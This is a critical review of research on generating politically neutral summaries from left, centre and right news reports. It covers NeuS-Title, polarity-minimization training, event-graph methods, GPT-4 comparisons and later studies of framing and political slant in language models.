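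NeuS-Title generated the title "House Panel Requests Documents", a shortened version of the centre outlet's headline. Its summary reports that the House Select Committee on Intelligence requested documents from 81 people and entities close to Trump, including two of his sons and Jared Kushner. The summary reads like neutral reporting. Lee and colleagues present it as a success and suggest that the title led to the right framing.

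The summary names the wrong committee, an error that the arousal score does not reflect. The left-leaning report attributes the requests to the Judiciary Committee, and the House Judiciary Committee (2019) announced them on 4 March. The title may have contributed to the error, since "House Panel" does not specify the committee. The summary also omits the reasons for the investigation, which the reference includes.

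An entry on the first Trump impeachment inquiry shows a different problem, with each model's summary giving only one side's complaint. The State Department had stopped Sondland from testifying, and the AllSides summary includes Trump's dismissal of the hearing as a "kangaroo court". NeuS-Title reports the Democrats' accusation that the administration was blocking witnesses but omits Trump's response, which NeuSFT quotes at length without the accusation. NeuS-Title's summary is the calmer of the two.

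### Remaining errors

Lee and colleagues checked some of NeuS-Title's failures by hand and found that the generated title was sometimes inaccurate. Errors in the title carried over into the summary and hurt the overall results. The researchers suggest improving the titles first, but they do not report how many summaries had this problem, so the possible gain from better titles is unknown.

They also identify subtle word choice, such as "stalled", as a weakness. They propose borrowing methods that rewrite a text's style without changing its content. They also recommend existing techniques against hallucination, which they expect to help more with informational bias than lexical bias.

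The researchers warn in their ethics section that an automatic system may replace a known bias in the sources with a new one from the training data or the model. They advise publishers to always show a generated summary with its original sources. A reader with the left-leaning report at hand could catch the wrong committee, but only by making the kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues wanted to spare news aggregator users.

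## Training that minimizes polarity, and comparison with large language models

NeuS-Title learns neutral writing only by imitating AllSides' titles and summaries. In December 2023, three of its five authors, including Bang, published a method that also trains the model to write the slanted reports. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, another major language technology venue.

### Turning left into right and back

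The main task stays the same: the model reads three reports in random order and learns to write the AllSides summary. In a second task, it reads one slanted report and learns to write the report from the other side. Bang and colleagues add the two losses together:

total loss = summarization loss + λ × polarity loss

The polarity loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the target report, word by word, given the source report. It covers both directions, from left-leaning to right-leaning reports and from right-leaning to left-leaning ones. The weight λ sets how much this second task counts.

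Bang and colleagues teach a model to write partisan text in order to make it neutral. They argue that a model trained to turn left-leaning reports into right-leaning ones, and the reverse, must focus on what the two reports share. This is plausible, because the shared facts are the easiest part of the task to learn. From a left-leaning report of a court ruling, a model can guess that the right-leaning report will name the court and the decision, but it can hardly guess that outlet's particular complaint.

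But the model could also learn each side's habits, such as writing "riot" where the other side writes "protest". No term in the loss measures the polarity of the summary. The model can also distinguish the two tasks, since one has three input reports and the other has one. Only experiments can show whether the second task makes the summaries more neutral.

For the second task, the researchers picked pairs of reports that differ strongly. They compared three measures of difference: valence, arousal (both from Mohammad's word list) and the number of unshared words. For two reports with word sets A and B, the last measure is:

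unshared words = | (A ∪ B) − (A ∩ B) |

"Police clear protest" and "police stop riot downtown" share only the word "police", so the count of unshared words is 5. Bang and colleagues treat this count as a measure of informational bias. It is a loose measure because "protest" and "riot", their own example of a lexical difference, add two to the count. Long reports also get higher counts than short ones.

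### Results of the 2023 method

The best variant, LR-Info, uses left-right pairs with many unshared words. It scores 1.78 on arousal, compared with 2.53 for NeuS-Title. Bang and colleagues describe this as a 7% reduction, which understates it, because 1.78 is about 30% lower than 2.53. The 7% seems to be the difference between how much each model reduces the source articles' score of 10.40, which is 82.9% for LR-Info and 75.7% for NeuS-Title.

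BLEU falls from 12.05 to 9.31, while BERTScore barely changes, from 70.50% to 70.19%. Bang and colleagues trust BERTScore more because they want the model to reword slanted phrases. But BLEU also penalizes output shorter than the reference, and shorter summaries tend to have lower arousal scores. In their example about a Trump speech to a conservative conference, NeuS-Title's summary includes the statement that he "is expected to attack President Joe Biden's immigration policies". LR-Info's summary omits it. The researchers call the statement bias-inducing, though a former president's planned remarks are arguably the news in this story.

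The result also depends heavily on λ. In the table, LR stands for left-right pairs, and LRC for pairs that may include a centre report. The means are simple averages of the four scores.

| Variant | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | Mean arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Valence | 2.49 | 2.61 | 2.49 | 2.34 | 2.48 |
| LR-Arousal | 2.13 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| LR-Info | 2.14 | 1.78 | 2.21 | 2.39 | 2.13 |
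| LRC-Arousal | 2.63 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 2.41 | 2.31 |
| LRC-Info | 2.26 | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

Eighteen of the 20 scores are below NeuS-Title's 2.53, so the second task probably does lower arousal, but the size of the effect is less certain. Raising λ from 0.7 to 1 raises LR-Info's score by 0.43 points, more than the gap between NeuS-Title and plain fine-tuning. For four of the five variants, the main results use the λ with the lowest score, apparently on the test set, which favours runs that scored low by chance. When the scores are averaged across λ, LR-Info is about 16% below NeuS-Title and no longer has a lead over LR-Arousal. It also loses most of its lead over LRC-Info, which weakens the claim that the model learns more from the two extremes than from pairs with a centre report.

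An editor who cares about content might prefer LRC-Info with λ = 1.5, a version that Bang and colleagues do not highlight. Its language is calmer than NeuS-Title's, with an arousal score of 2.14, and it loses almost no content, with a BLEU of 11.78 and a BERTScore of 70.74%.

Bang and colleagues report a smaller dataset than the 2022 paper, yet their baseline scores for the older models are the same as in 2022. If they copied those scores, the old and new models may have been tested on different events.

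Training in one direction gives much weaker results. LR-Info scores 2.33 if it learns only to turn left into right, and 2.47 if it learns only the reverse. Bang and colleagues explain that a single direction pushes the model towards the opposite slant, but their examples do not consistently support this. The model trained only from right to left repeats part of the left-leaning headline, "The Blue Wave Is Real, and It's a Monster", for an entry on the 2018 midterms, but for the entry on Trump's church visit it produces "Trump Pays Homage to Church Burned in Riots", which is close to the right-leaning headline. The results may also be weaker simply because dropping a direction leaves the model with less of the extra training.

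LR-Info generated the title "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests" for the church visit. Bang and colleagues praise the change from "riots" to "protests". Although this wording is neutral, the title keeps the right-leaning outlet's selection of facts, since it includes the burning from that outlet's headline and omits the tear gas from the other two. For the 2018 midterms, LR-Info generated "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election", which has no slant but gives almost no information.

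Three annotators from outside the United States, all self-described moderates, compared LR-Info with NeuS-Title on 30 events. By majority vote, they judged LR-Info less biased on 16 events, more biased on 7, and tied on 7. Bang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019. If we leave out the ties, a binomial test gives about 0.05 one-sided and 0.09 two-sided. The annotators probably preferred LR-Info, but 30 events are too few to be sure.

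### A map of events

The HKUST methods never tell the model which statements the reports have in common. Lei and Huang, at Texas A&M University, supply this information as a graph, in four steps:

1. A classifier finds the words that denote events, such as "blocked" or "denied".
2. A second classifier labels each event with one of ten moral judgments, such as care, harm, fairness or subversion, or as non-moral.
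3. Further classifiers link events within a report if they are the same event, if one precedes or causes the other, or if one is part of the other.
4. Another system links mentions of the same event in different reports.

The links between reports show which events several outlets cover and which appear in only one. Lei and Huang illustrate this with a court's refusal to reinstate Trump's travel ban in 2017. All three reports mention the reinstatement, but only the right-leaning one includes the vow to use "all legal means" to protect Americans, and only the left-leaning one describes Trump as challenging "the constitutional checks on his power".

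An average graph has about 26 events but only 3.4 links between reports. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the classifier that finds events scores 89, while the ones for causes and moral judgments score 56 and 41. A model that relies on the graph will therefore get a lot of wrong information about who is passing moral judgment on what.

Lei and Huang fed the graph to a summarization model both as tables of text in the prompt and as an embedding from a separate network. They fine-tuned two models on the AllSides data: LED, a variant of BART for long texts, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. They could not attach an embedding to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they asked these models to describe the events and their relations before writing the summary.

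The HKUST researchers introduced a polarization score to measure informational bias. A classifier trained on AllSides articles estimates the probability that a text is liberal, centre or conservative. The score is the sum of the liberal and conservative probabilities, so a summary rated 20% liberal, 10% conservative and 70% centre scores 30.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Polarization | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
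| NeuS-Title | 39.09 | 38.51 | 2.53 |
| Bang and colleagues | – | – | 2.48 |
| LED, fine-tuned | 40.30 | 31.97 | 2.45 |
| LED with graph | 42.96 | 28.14 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 42.26 | 30.30 | 2.81 |
| Llama-2 with graph | 45.14 | 27.89 | 2.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.01 | 77.25 | 5.52 |
| GPT-3.5 with one example | 41.95 | 44.29 | 4.08 |
| GPT-3.5 with event reasoning | 43.20 | 32.37 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 | 42.36 | 75.86 | 5.34 |
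| GPT-4 with event reasoning | 42.61 | 31.77 | 3.60 |

The graph improves every score for LED and Llama-2. Lei and Huang also conclude that it beats earlier methods, but for arousal this depends on which earlier result they list. They list 2.48, the score for LR-Valence, the weakest variant from Bang and colleagues. LR-Info's 1.78 would be the lowest arousal score in the table, below the 1.97 for LED with the graph.

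NeuS-Title's arousal score in the table may also come from the 2022 test set, so it is unclear how the model would compare with LED on the same events.

The polarization score also has a weakness, because it equates neutral writing with the style of centre outlets. It can rank models differently from the arousal score. BART-CNN, which was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, has a lower arousal score than BART-Multi (3.16 against 5.10) but a higher polarization score (76.67 against 54.47).

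### GPT-4 against NeuS-Title

GPT-4's summaries scored as far more biased than those of the 2022 model, NeuS-Title, with about twice the arousal and polarization on automatic measures. However, Lei and Huang prompted GPT-4 only with "Please summarize the given text", followed by the three articles, and did not ask for neutrality or mention that the articles came from opposing outlets. NeuS-Title had been trained on more than 2,000 AllSides summaries. The result therefore describes GPT-4's default behaviour and does not show how well it can write neutrally when asked.

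Adding one example to GPT-3.5's prompt, a set of articles with its AllSides summary, and asking the model to imitate the style cut polarization from 77 to 44 and arousal from 5.52 to 4.08. That is about three quarters of the total improvement that Lei and Huang obtained with event reasoning. Their event-reasoning prompt also contains an example, so the reasoning accounts for only the remaining quarter. They did not test GPT-4 with an example alone.

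Two graduate students, who reported centrist views, also rated the summaries without knowing which system wrote them. Higher is better in every column.

| System | Lexical bias | Informational bias | No hallucination | Content recovery | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title | 85.90 | 88.46 | 71.79 | 68.42 | 61.54 |
| GPT-4 | 80.77 | 79.49 | 89.74 | 97.43 | 97.43 |
| LED with graph | 92.10 | 85.90 | 85.00 | 78.95 | 89.47 |
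| Llama-2 with graph | 91.02 | 89.74 | 84.21 | 87.18 | 100.00 |

The raters found GPT-4 somewhat more biased than NeuS-Title and much better at everything else. Lei and Huang write that the raters judged 50 events, but the percentages only fit 38 to 40 summaries per system. For example, 97.43% is 38 out of 39, and no score out of 50 gives that percentage. If so, NeuS-Title missed important content in 12 of 38 summaries and GPT-4 in one of 39. The bias questions allowed scores of 0, 1 or 2, so GPT-4 did worse by 4 points out of 78 on wording and 7 out of 78 on information.

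These gaps in bias are small enough that a few changed ratings would close them. The gaps in content and accuracy are much larger, and they matter more to a reader because omitting the main event or inventing one does more harm than a slightly loaded adjective. The raters' scores also do little to support the idea that GPT-4's wording is twice as charged. Its high arousal score may come partly from longer summaries, but Lei and Huang do not report lengths.

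### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama-2 both date from 2023, and there appears to be no published test of 2026 models on the AllSides data. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, and the results there depend heavily on who or what judges the output.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 systems, from BART to GPT-4, with human writers. Their benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 machine-written summaries of single BBC articles. One human summary reported a study's finding that donkey and water buffalo meat had been sold as burgers in South Africa. A system summarizing the same article wrote of a "growing scandal", wording that can also fit the facts but encourages a particular emotional reaction to them.

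Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. A linguist checked 320 of the summaries and found framing in 77.8% of those the models had labeled as framed and in 16.3% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi use these rates to correct the totals. If the models label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 77.8% + 0.4 × 16.3%, or about 53%. The correction assumes that the models err equally often on every system's summaries, which is doubtful when GPT models judge other GPT models.

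Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed more than the human writers did, and nearly all of them did so in political news. Smaller models framed less, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey an angle. Models fine-tuned on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower, which fits the AllSides results, where imitating a house style accounts for most of the improvement. The human writers themselves framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of health and science stories.

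A publisher today would more likely write a prompt than fine-tune BART. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a prompt-based news-writing system that summarizes the case for and against a topic, then asks a language model to merge the two with equal representation and without emotionally charged phrases. Huang and colleagues tested such prompts on 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 181 events covered by left, centre and right outlets. Step-by-step guidelines helped most consistently. But in all three families, the debiasing prompts reduced the share of people, places and organizations that the summaries kept. Lee and colleagues faced the same conflict between neutrality and content in 2021. None of the prompts much changed how positively or negatively the summaries portrayed the people in them.

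Huang and colleagues also found that centre-leaning content made up 4% to 22% of the summaries when the input was evenly balanced, far below the expected third. Right-leaning content had the largest share for ten of the 13 models.

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found nearly the opposite in nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They had each model summarize 1,000 single articles in four ways: faithfully, and from a centrist, left or right perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled about nine in ten or more of each model's centrist summaries as centrist, along with many that were supposed to be partisan. When asked for a right-wing summary, Grok 4 produced a recognizable one 83% of the time and GPT-5 61%, while none of the four open models got above 17%.

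Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models probably does not fully explain the contradiction. The studies also used different inputs and judges. Huang and colleagues used a small classifier trained on news articles, while Kennedy and colleagues used a large model from a group that tends to label things centrist. When Kennedy and colleagues had the nine models sort 12,000 articles by leaning, all the commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, overused the centre label. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but they did not test this, and they acknowledge that the judge may be biased.

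Together, the results make it likely that a recent model can write a centrist-sounding summary when asked, but they provide little evidence about whether it would choose the right facts from three conflicting reports.

### Slant in the models' own writing

The HKUST group has since turned from slant in the news to slant in language models. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (ACL 2024), Bang, Chen, Lee and Fung examined eleven open models. As in the work on news, they separated what a text says from how it says it. Kennedy and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of systematic differences between models and between prompts.

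This slant matters for neutral summaries because a model may add its own leaning to that of its sources, a risk the group had raised in 2022. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin had seven models write 10,850 news articles from collections of political opinions. The articles tended to lean left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions were balanced. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites several studies that found a left-of-centre tendency in most leading models, with mixed results for Grok.

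Such findings depend on how the models are tested. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the political compass questionnaire to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format.
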